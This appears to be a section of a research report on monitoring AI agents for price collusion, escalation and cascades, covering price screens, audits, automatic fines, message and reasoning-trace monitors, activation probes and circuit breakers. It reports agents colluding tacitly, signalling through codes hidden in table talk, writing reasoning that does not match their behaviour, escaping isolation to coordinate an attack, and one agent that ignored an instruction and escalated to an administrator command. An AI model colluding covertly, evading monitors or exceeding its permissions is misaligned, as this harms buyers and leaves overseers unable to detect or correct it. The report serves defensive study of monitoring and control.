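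A monitor that compares only rival sellers would miss some distortions. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit shopping agents' biases. For example, if many shopping agents take the first offer, a platform could list high-commission sellers first while those sellers raise their prices. The platform could detect this by shuffling the results in a small share of searches and checking whether shoppers pay less in those searches. But the platform might profit from the distortion, so a regulator may have to order the test.

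### Known cartels and the problem of false alarms

Screens have their best record in public contracts, where researchers can test them on cartels that authorities have already exposed. Idowu and colleagues summarise several such studies. García Rodríguez and co-authors found that the spread of bids and the order of winners reliably separated rigged contracts from competitive ones. Huber and co-authors showed that a screen trained on cases in one jurisdiction could work in others, and Wallimann and co-authors developed screens that still worked when only some bidders were colluding.

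These results are encouraging, but the survey gives no error rates for them. The test cases are also detected cartels, which may have been clumsier than undetected ones. Some of the contracts labelled competitive may have been rigged too. The cartels were groups of people who had made agreements, so the results provide little evidence about AI agents that reach high prices by reacting to each other.

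Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 markets, of which 1%, or 100, are collusive. The screen catches 80% of the collusive markets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- 100 × 80% = 80 true alerts
- 9,900 × 5% = 495 false alerts

Only 80 of the 575 alerts, or 14%, are correct, and the screen misses 20 collusive markets. If each alert takes an investigator two weeks to check, the regulator needs about 25 investigators for a year. Running the screen every week would make this worse, because with a 5% error rate each time, a competitive market would trigger two or three false alerts a year.

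| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Screen wrongly flags 0.5% of competitive markets instead of 5% | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 10% of markets are collusive | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| Regulator also requires a second, independent screen of equal accuracy | 64 | 25 | 72% |

The third row suggests that regulators should start with markets where collusion is more likely, such as those with two or three sellers, all using pricing agents. The second screen appears to help even more, but the figure assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If a rise in wholesale costs triggers both, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

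### Innocent reasons for similar prices

If two shops buy kettles from the same factory and the factory raises its price by £8, both shops may raise their prices from £22 to £30 on the same day without colluding. Investigators can check for a shared cost increase by looking at the same product in other markets, or by waiting to see whether the shops' prices fall when the factory's price does. They could also use the suppliers' invoices, though a regulator would usually need legal powers to get them.

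Sellers' prices may also move together because their agents use the same model. Two copies of a model that read the same news about a coming shortage could both raise prices without reacting to each other. But in simulations by Pierucci and colleagues, pairs of agents built on different models colluded about as much as pairs built on the same one. A monitor therefore can't assume that using different models protects a market from collusion, or that a shared model explains similar prices.

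Sources disagree about whether tracking rivals' prices is suspicious. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, argues that it is mostly normal competition, which software makes cheaper. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) replies to this kind of argument that when real pricing algorithms lower prices, the reductions soon give way to higher prices. The German evidence supports the antitrust institute's concern for areas with a few stations that all use the software, but not for every market with pricing software.

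Shared data can even increase competition. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) concludes that businesses with limited capacity compete harder when they share information about occupancy. Hotels that know which nights their rivals have empty rooms, for example, can compete for those nights instead of setting prices for an average one. A hotel also has less to gain from colluding with rivals that are nearly full, because they couldn't take many of its guests anyway. A screen that treated all information sharing as a sign of collusion would flag these hotels for sharing that can make them compete harder.

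### What competition law covers

An investigator may establish that sellers are colluding tacitly and still have no legal case. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities have concentrated on communication between companies because it is hard to be sure that collusion caused a high price. When people set prices, investigators also can't inspect the strategies in their heads. In most countries, a company that independently adopts pricing software doesn't currently break the law, even if prices rise.

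The law is clearer when competitors share private information through the same software company. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, a maker of pricing software, claiming that it helped landlords coordinate rents. Investigators in such a case can look for evidence of an arrangement between the companies. There may be no such evidence if each company has separately told its agent to maximize profit.

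Some governments are moving towards broader rules. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* cites a recent California law that helps people bring collusion claims without direct evidence of a conspiracy. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if more evidence of collusion emerged, companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

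The usual reason for tolerating tacit collusion is that people find it hard to sustain. That reason doesn't apply to agents that can sustain it easily. But a ban based on high prices alone would also catch sellers whose costs had risen or whose product was popular, so regulators would need evidence about how the agents behave as well.

### Auditing a pricing agent

An audit could supply that evidence, but language models are harder to audit than conventional software. Clark and Ershov point out that conventional software has its pricing rules in the code, so an authority could identify rules that encourage collusion and forbid them. A language model's rules aren't written down. An auditor wouldn't learn much from the agent's instructions either, since Fish and colleagues raised prices with wording that sounded harmless. Asking the model doesn't help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT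 whether it would lead a shop to collude, the reply was no.

An auditor would therefore have to test the agent's behaviour. To audit one of the kettle sellers, the auditor might take these steps:

1. Obtain the exact model version, instructions and stored memory from the week before prices rose.
2. Restart the agent from that point in a simulated market with a rival charging £30.
3. In one set of runs, keep the rival at £30 whatever the agent does, and see whether the agent learns to undercut it.
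4. In another set, make the rival cut its price to £25 once and then return to £30, and record how far and for how long the agent responds.
5. Repeat each test many times, since language models can respond differently to the same information.

If the agent undercuts a rival that never reacts but stays at £30 against one that retaliates, this suggests that the threat of retaliation is keeping its price high. If it never undercuts anyone, it may just be bad at making money. Matching a price cut is weak evidence of collusion, because a competitive shop might do the same to keep its customers.

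The audit depends on records that many companies may not have. Ren and colleagues note that model providers sometimes update their models without the user's involvement, so the version that set the price may no longer be running. They reviewed studies of trading agents and found that none recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

Steps 2 to 5 are a multi-agent test, run after buyers have already paid the higher price. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run similar tests before release, to complement later investigations. According to Ren and colleagues, European financial rules already require investment firms to test their trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records of what they do. These rules are a useful precedent for pricing agents, although a test that works for a conventional algorithm may be less reliable for a language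 model whose memory keeps changing.

### Marketplace rules and automatic fines

A marketplace can set its own conditions for sellers without waiting for competition law to change. It can also make collusion harder without proving that any has occurred. Idowu and colleagues describe three measures from human markets. Auctioneers can use sealed bids, which let a company break a secret agreement without its partners noticing until it has won. Authorities can limit announcements about future prices, as the European Commission did with container shipping companies in 2016. They can also help new competitors enter. When Free Mobile entered the French market in 2012, the three existing phone companies responded with cheaper brands that they had previously avoided offering.

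Online shops are harder to protect by hiding information, because a marketplace must show prices to shoppers and a seller's agent can pose as a shopper to see them. Similarly, published prices in the German petrol market help drivers and researchers but also let stations watch each other.

A marketplace could also penalise suspicious behaviour directly. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and co-authors that penalised learning programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased, probably because the first seller to raise its price would be penalised. In a real market, such a rule would also penalise a shop that charged more for a better kettle.

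Pierucci and colleagues tested a more elaborate system in January 2026, based on their earlier proposal for public rules and automatic sanctions. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Lin and co-authors had already shown that language models in this game tend to divide the market, with each firm taking over one product. The agents couldn't send each other messages. Pierucci and colleagues used three models in six pairings and ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and enforced rules.

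In the enforced version, a simple program checked each round for the patterns described above, such as one firm dominating a product. A firm received a warning the first time it was flagged. Fines then started at 35% of the round's profit and rose to 75% and finally 100%, with a minimum of $200. Repeat offenders could be suspended from the market, and firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines.

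| Result | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and agents running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but it took a lot of intervention. The system acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms involved had not behaved suspiciously for long enough.

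These results show that language models can respond to penalties when they ignore instructions. They are weaker evidence that buyers would benefit, because the system fined firms for specialising and dominating products, and the researchers used the same two features to measure collusion. An agent could therefore improve its score by avoiding the patterns that triggered fines while finding another way to keep prices high. Profits also fell, which suggests more competition, but part of the fall came from the fines. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds, and want to test the system with more firms and communication between them.

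In the simulation, the researchers could also calculate the competitive and monopoly outcomes exactly, and they used both to set the thresholds for alerts. A real marketplace operator would have to guess those outcomes. With the error rates in the earlier example, automatic fines would punish sellers in 495 competitive markets and 80 collusive ones. Starting with warnings, as this system did, limits the damage from false alarms but also delays fines for colluding sellers.

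Fines work best where sellers can't easily leave or start again under a new identity. A marketplace that has verified which company owns each agent could fine the company instead of the agent, and require a deposit to cover future fines. In the open setting, no operator can collect the fine or keep the agent out of the market.

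## Finding collusion in messages, reasoning and model internals

A price screen can show that two sellers' prices look collusive, but not how the sellers arrived at them. Monitors can also examine the messages agents exchange, the reasoning traces they write before acting, and their activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text. Messages are the easiest of these for an outsider to obtain, and activations are the hardest.

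### Reading the messages

Two kinds of software can check agents' messages for signs of collusion. A text classifier is a small program that researchers train on conversations labelled as collusive or honest. The simplest kind counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to those more common in the collusive conversations. An overseer model is a language model that reads a conversation and answers a question such as whether an agent is secretly coordinating with another. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the score. With either kind, the operator first runs the software on honest conversations, then sets a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1%.

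Both would probably catch a kettle seller's agent that wrote to its rival, "Let's both stay at £30," and agents are sometimes that open. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tried a word-counting classifier on conversations from an experiment by Shi and co-authors, in which agents that reviewed each other's work sometimes colluded without being told to. The classifier's AUROC was 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen collusive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The classifier did well because the agents discussed the collusion in the text it read.

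Software that reads messages does much worse when colluders are discreet. In Mohsin and Rahman's own experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 runs, at least one agent had secret instructions to steer the group towards the option that the evidence didn't support. If several agents had these instructions, they could also talk in a channel hidden from the monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, two text classifiers caught 18% and 20% of the attempts before the vote, and two overseer models caught 10% and 25%.

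The main reason is that in 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. These silent attempts usually failed, so the monitors missed less harm than the percentages suggest. Both overseers were also small models. A stronger one might do better, but it couldn't find evidence that isn't in the public messages. When the overseers also saw the votes, their AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97. An investigator can use the votes too, but only after the group has decided.

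Identifying the agents responsible is harder than detecting collusion. Mohsin and Rahman scored each monitor by comparing the agents it named with the actual colluders, dividing the number of agents on both lists by the number on at least one. The text classifier scored 0.56 and the better overseer 0.29. Ren and colleagues cite a similar result for ordinary failures in groups of agents, where the best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

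After release, a marketplace's operator can also read any private channels it provides, so it might do better than the monitors in the committee experiment. A company that runs all its own agents can do the same, as can a model's provider if its confidentiality promises allow it. But none of them can read a channel they don't know about. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes how, before the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found an unsanctioned way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to coordinate the attack.

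### Concealed signals and unreadable language

In hidden-message collusion, the monitor can read every message and still miss the coordination. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with games of blackjack. Before each game, two agents agreed on a new code that would pass as ordinary table talk. One counted cards and used the code to tell the other when the remaining cards favoured the player, so the other could bet more. Even after seeing examples of other kinds of collusion, an overseer running on Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games. According to Oxford Engineering, when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusive, including the honest ones.

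Stronger overseers may improve on this, but Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Schroeder de Witt and co-authors showing that a hidden message can in principle be impossible to detect from the text alone. A clean transcript therefore can't prove that agents aren't coordinating. A platform can have another model reword each message before delivery, but Rose and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. It could also restrict sellers' agents to exchanging, for example, only a price, a quantity and a delivery date. That would leave less room for hidden signals than free text, but the agents would lose the flexibility that makes language models useful negotiators.

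Agents' messages can also become unreadable without the agents trying to hide anything. If developers train a group of agents together and reward only the result, nothing in the training keeps the messages in ordinary English. The agents may drift into a shorthand that people can't follow, and the scores from a classifier trained on ordinary conversations would then be of little use. A platform could check for this by regularly asking people to explain a sample of messages. If the share they could explain fell over time, that would show the message monitor was becoming less reliable, though it wouldn't prove collusion.

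None of these methods can detect tacit collusion, which involves no messages.

### Reasoning traces

A kettle seller's reasoning trace might contain an explanation that its messages lack: "If I cut the price to £28, the other shop will match it, so I will stay at £30." But the trace is the model's own account and may leave out what determined the price.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined how well traces match behaviour. They had nine language models set prices over 300 rounds in simulated markets with two sellers. Eight of the models repeated the task with three sellers. For the two-seller markets, another model listed the causes that each trace mentioned, such as the rival's last price. The researchers then used statistical tests on the price history to find which factors predicted the agent's choices, and scored the match between the two lists from 0 to 1. The table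 shows five of the nine models. A negative profit-gain index means that the sellers earned less than they would under competition.

| Model | Index, two sellers | Index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
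| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Sonnet and Llama had almost the same match score, yet Sonnet colluded nearly perfectly with one rival while Llama priced so low that it hurt itself. GPT-5 described its own behaviour most accurately but kept prices above the competitive level. A regulator who treated inaccurate reasoning as a warning sign would have given GPT-5 low priority. Across all nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and accuracy, although with so few models they could have detected only a strong one.

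These results don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring of reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Lee and Park measured whether the traces were accurate, but did not test whether an overseer reading them could pick out the colluders. They also compared each agent's stated attitude, competitive or cooperative, with its prices. The match was closest for the Claude models, which set cooperative prices when they wrote about cooperating. As Lee and Park acknowledge, an overseer looking for cooperative intentions might therefore have caught Sonnet, the most collusive model in the study.

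*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a more direct test. The researchers altered the internal activity of a small DeepSeek-R1 model to make it more or less collusive, which moved the average profit-gain index from 0.01 to 0.78. They then asked an overseer to estimate from the traces how likely it was that the agents were colluding, and the estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. Seven overseers scored the traces, and none of their scores tracked the change in behaviour.

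This shows that an agent's written reasoning can fail to match its behaviour, but not how often this happens in unaltered agents. In the same study, an explicit instruction to collude did change the traces noticeably. Traces may therefore help expose a company that has told its agent to fix prices, though an investigator who can get the traces can probably get the instructions too.

A deployer can read its own agents' reasoning traces if the model's provider supplies them in full. A marketplace would need a rule requiring sellers to hand over their agents' traces, and the sellers could alter them first. Incriminating traces can be useful leads, but finding nothing suspicious in them is only weak evidence that the agents aren't colluding.

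### Warning agents and training against a monitor

Telling agents that they will be monitored may improve their behaviour, depending on what the warning covers. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an experiment in which researchers added such warnings to the instructions of two pricing agents. The average profit-gain index was 0.44 with no warning. It fell to 0.28 when the instructions said that someone would monitor the agents' behaviour, or both their behaviour and their thoughts. A warning about thoughts alone made no difference.

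The paper describes the overall improvement as marginal. The drop from 0.44 to 0.28 is larger than that suggests, but with 20 runs per condition it could be due to chance, and the agents still earned more than they would have under competition. In one condition, agents whose instructions hinted at collusion colluded significantly more after being told that their thoughts would be monitored, yet their traces looked no more collusive than before. Telling agents about monitoring takes almost no effort, but a deployer shouldn't count on it to prevent collusion.

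Warnings can also make a detector less effective. Mohsin and Rahman told agents in their committee experiment that a monitor was reading their messages and internal state. Their activation-based detector then caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%, and only 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Most of the loss came from a general fall in the detector's scores, and they recovered much of it by lowering the threshold. An operator that warns its agents should therefore set the threshold using honest agents that have received the same warning.

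Training against a monitor is riskier. If a developer penalises an agent in training whenever an overseer flags its messages, the agent can avoid the penalty by ceasing to collude or by colluding in ways the overseer misses, and the training rewards both equally. Rose and colleagues cite experiments by Mathew and co-authors in which simple hidden messages emerged from badly designed training incentives, without anyone asking for them. They also cite research showing that reasoning traces become less reliable as evidence when training puts pressure on them. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the result.

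### How a probe works

A probe looks for signs of collusion in a model's activations instead of its text. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *z* stands for the activations, *d* for the weights and *s* for the agent's score. Suppose a model had only three activations, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.6, −0.8 and 0. The score would be 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0. Real models have thousands of activations at each step. Researchers record activations from agents known to be colluding and agents known to be honest, then use a standard statistical method to find the weights that best separate the two groups.

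Collusion involves more than one agent, so the monitor has to combine several scores. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of doing this. The two simplest can be illustrated with four agents that score 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2. One method takes the highest score, 2.1. The other subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, which gives 1.95 − 0.25 = 1.70. If four honest agents are discussing a fraud case, the topic might raise all their scores, to 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8. The highest score is then still 2.0, but the difference between the pairs is only 0.10, so the second method avoids a false alarm. However, it assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding. A third method instead measures how similar the agents' whole patterns of activations are, since exchanging hidden signals may change how agents process the same conversation. The remaining two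 are classifiers that combine several of these features.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested these methods on NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks with three parts. In the first, committees of four agents vote on 50 questions in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Each committee votes once honestly and once with two colluders, who plan beforehand in a private channel. The second part has 72 runs of six kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. The third is the blackjack game, with 20 collusive and 20 honest runs.

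The researchers trained the probes only on the committees, then applied them unchanged to the other two parts. This comparison matters for monitoring after release, when agents will face situations the probes' designers didn't foresee. All four models had downloadable weights. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five methods.

| Model | New tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
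| Qwen3 32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (three of the six new tasks) | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The blackjack results are impressive because overseers reading the same conversations did so badly. But the best method varied by model, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to choose. On GPT-OSS, comparing activation patterns scored 0.99 in blackjack, while subtracting the bottom pair's scores from the top pair's scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

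A method with a high AUROC can also miss many collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. On the new tasks, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of the collusive runs when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%. In blackjack, one method caught every collusive game at that limit. But there were only 20 honest games, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, which would be unusable where collusion is rare. Group size also affected detection. With eight agents instead of four, the best AUROC for Qwen on the new tasks was 0.74, though it remained almost perfect in blackjack.

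Mohsin and Rahman found that thresholds carry over to new tasks less well than rankings. They trained a different probe on committee votes and applied it to code reviews, then did the reverse. The AUROC stayed above 0.96 both times, but a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. An operator can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest activity from the new task, if it can be reasonably sure the activity is honest.

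### Being told to collude and deciding to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. To test for this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's couldn't tell the refusers from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal, and it flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

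Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, including refusers among its honest examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote with a 1% false alarm rate, far more than any monitor that read the public messages. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop. With other models and with code reviews, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the probe detects something besides the instruction.

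A probe that detects instructions is still useful, because a company would want to know if an attacker had slipped a command to collude into a web page its agents read, even if every agent refused. In the committee experiment, a live alarm usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived. The probe also detected instructions in wordings it was not trained on, whereas a word-counting classifier applied to the agents' instructions and private messages caught only 49% of attempts. The company shouldn't suspend an agent on this evidence alone, since the agent may have refused.

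To detect the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to join the scheme, then trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The best version caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate, and training on more examples of agents that had joined didn't help. In another test, they trained a collusive goal into a model, so no instruction mentioned collusion. The stronger probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive groups.

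Results are weakest for collusion that nobody asked for. Rose and colleagues recreated the task by Shi and co-authors, with a fault that prevented two agents from sending each other enough information to check their work. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. An overseer found only two cases in which the agents' written explanations mentioned coordinating, so monitoring the text would also have missed nearly all of these approvals. Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly. On the original conversations from Shi and co-authors, where agents did discuss the collusion, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while their word-counting classifier scored 0.89. Neither paper tested probes on pricing agents that collude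 tacitly, like the kettle sellers.

### Who can run a probe after release

Running a probe requires the activations of every agent in the group. A company can record these if it runs its own agents on a model with downloadable weights, and Rose and colleagues suggest this as one of the main uses for probes. For example, the company could monitor agents that review code or draft documents together, and stop a job before a customer receives the result. It would need to train a new probe whenever it changed models.

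A marketplace can't run probes on rival sellers' agents if they use closed models, because it receives only the agents' messages and prices. A closed model's provider can run probes on it, but its customers can't. If one kettle seller uses a model from OpenAI and the other uses one from Anthropic, each provider can score only one of the two agents. The providers would have to share their scores and find a way to compare them, since the same score can mean different things on different models. In both sets of experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so there is no evidence yet of how well probes would work across two companies' models.

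## Catching escalation and cascades in time

Escalation and cascades can be over within an hour, so the speed of the response matters as much as the accuracy of the alert. By contrast, a monitor that finds collusion a week late can still limit the damage, because collusion can last for months.

### How escalation and cascades grow

In escalation, each agent responds more strongly than the other just acted. Suppose agent A's response is always *a* times as strong as B's last action, and B's is always *b* times as strong as A's. Each full exchange then multiplies the strength of the dispute by *a* × *b*, so the dispute grows if that product is greater than 1 and dies down if it is less than 1.

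In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $24 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who drew attention to the listing, worked out that one program set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other seller then set its price at about 1.2706 times the new one. Together they raised both prices by about 27% a day, which would take a $50 book to $24 million in about 55 days. If the programs had reacted every second, the same rise would have taken about 55 seconds.

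In a cascade, each affected agent affects an average of *R* others. Suppose an agent sends a false safety warning about a kettle to ten shopping agents, and each has a 15% chance of believing it and sending it to ten more. *R* is then 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, and the number of newly affected agents grows by half at each step. The tenth step adds about 58 agents. If the agents check such warnings with the manufacturer and only 7.5% pass them on, *R* falls to 0.75. The cascade then dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *R*) = 4 agents, including the first.

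*R* can hide large differences between agents, because one that sends instructions to hundreds of others matters far more than one that talks to two. *R* also falls as the cascade runs out of new agents to affect, so growth is steadily exponential only in the early stage, when stopping the cascade does the most good.

### Signs that a monitor can measure

One sign of a cascade is that many agents do the same thing at once. If 1,000 shopping agents each have a 0.1% chance of switching energy supplier in a given hour, the operator should expect about one switch. Forty switches would be almost impossible if the agents were acting independently. The cause could still be harmless, such as a price cut, so the operator would need to check what the agents had read beforehand.

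Message volume is easy to measure, and its growth rate is more useful to an operator than its level, since a large marketplace is always busier than a small one. On Moltbook, for example, bursts of posts were enough to reveal spam campaigns. But a cascade that spreads through prices or a shared document may produce no messages, and volume can also fall because the agents have moved to another channel.

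To detect escalation, an operator can rank actions by the harm they could do and look for agents moving up the ranking. Researchers scored actions in a similar way in the war-game simulations. For coding agents, the ranking might run from editing a file to disabling another agent's account to deleting that agent's work.

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe a case at a university laboratory that used six agents. The head of the laboratory sent the main agent an article about a software tool, for discussion only. The agent had already acknowledged an instruction not to install the tool. Within 12 minutes, it installed 107 unauthorised components, then installed software for the whole machine, and finally tried a command that needed administrator rights. Each time a step failed, it tried a more powerful one. Only one agent was acting, so this wasn't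 escalation between agents, but the same ranking would have revealed it.

The last sign is an instruction that keeps reappearing in messages from agents with different principals. Searching for identical text misses reworded copies, so the operator may need a language model to compare meanings. The operator can also use the search to estimate *R*. If 40 agents repeat an instruction and 60 others repeat it after reading it from those 40, *R* is about 60/40 = 1.5. This estimate requires records of the messages each agent read as well as those it sent.

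### What a delay costs

Suppose harmful activity doubles every two hours. If the operator responds 12 hours after it starts, the activity has doubled six times and is 2⁶ = 64 times its initial level. In general, a delay of *t* multiplies the activity by 2^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time.

| Delay | Doubling every 2 hours | Doubling every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 1.003 times larger | 1.03 times larger |
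| 30 minutes | 1.2 times larger | 4 times larger |
| 2 hours | 2 times larger | 256 times larger |
| 12 hours | 64 times larger | No agents left to affect |

A 12-hour delay usually has several parts. Logs might take an hour to arrive, and the activity might take two more to cross the alert threshold. The alert might then wait five hours overnight for an analyst, who needs three hours to understand it and one more to get permission and stop the agents. A better detector that saved two hours would halve the final size, from 64 times the starting size to 32 times. An analyst on duty overnight would save five hours and reduce it to about 11 times.

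Lowering the alert threshold also saves time. At this growth rate, an alert set at 100 messages an hour would arrive 6.6 hours sooner than one set at 1,000. But ordinary activity would cross the lower threshold more often.

### Circuit breakers and transaction delays

A circuit breaker slows or stops activity when a measure crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. If Amazon had frozen any price that doubled within a week, the textbook's price would have stopped at about $100. A breaker could also restrict agents without shutting everything down, by limiting how many messages each one sends per minute or by blocking payments and deletions while letting them keep reading and answering.

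A transaction delay holds every order or payment for a fixed time before it takes effect. Suppose each affected agent affects two others and each step takes five minutes. After an hour, the cascade reaches its twelfth step, which affects 2¹² = 4,096 agents. If a ten-minute hold lengthens each step to 15 minutes, the cascade reaches only its fourth step in an hour, and that step affects 16 agents. The hold doesn't reduce *R*, however, so without further action the cascade will still reach its twelfth step, two hours later. The operator has to use the extra time to check the transactions and cancel the harmful ones.

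A company can build these controls into its own agents, and a marketplace can apply them to everyone who trades there. In the open setting, a bank can delay the payments it handles and a website can limit the requests it receives, but neither can slow the whole group. Agents may also move to a service with no limits.

### The Flash Crash

The best-known case of automated systems driving one another comes from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction of the crash that September.

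According to the regulators, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Futures are agreements to trade at a later date, and these tracked the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The investor's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and then sold them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

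At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover. No person could have understood the problem and acted in five seconds, but the pause gave buyers time to return.

The rule covered only the futures contract. Many individual shares kept falling after the pause, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. The circuit breaker for the whole stock market didn't trigger, because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7% and introduced pauses for individual shares. For AI agents too, a breaker on one marketplace or one kind of action may not stop the rest of a cascade.

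The five-second pause worked although no one knew what had caused the crash. The exchanges had recorded every trade, yet the explanation took months and remained in dispute. In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulation that they said had contributed to it.

### Setting the threshold

An operator can set a threshold using records of ordinary activity. For example, a marketplace might count messages every minute and stop trading when the count exceeds a level that only one ordinary minute in 1,000 exceeds. A day has 1,440 minutes, so trading would stop by mistake about 1.4 times a day. At one minute in 100,000, it would stop by mistake about once every 69 days. But a month of records contains only about 43,000 minutes, too few to show where that level lies. The records may also omit unusual but harmless days,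 such as a big sale.

The right threshold also depends on costs. Let *C* be the cost of a false stop, *L* the loss from letting a real cascade continue, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. If a stop prevents the whole loss, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a false stop costs a marketplace £20,000 in lost sales and a cascade would cost £980,000, the operator should stop whenever the probability of a cascade is above 2%. If it can pause only the suspicious agents, at a cost of £2,000, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. An operator with cheap, reversible stops can therefore act on weaker evidence.

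OpenAI's monitor for agents that work on long tasks uses a reversible stop. If the agent seems to be getting around a user's restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. But a user who sees many false alarms may start dismissing alerts without checking them.

Stopping an agent by mistake can do harm beyond lost sales. An agent that halts after reserving stock but before paying for it leaves the seller unable to offer that stock to anyone else. Pausing one market can also disrupt others. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges automatically paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds that held paused shares.

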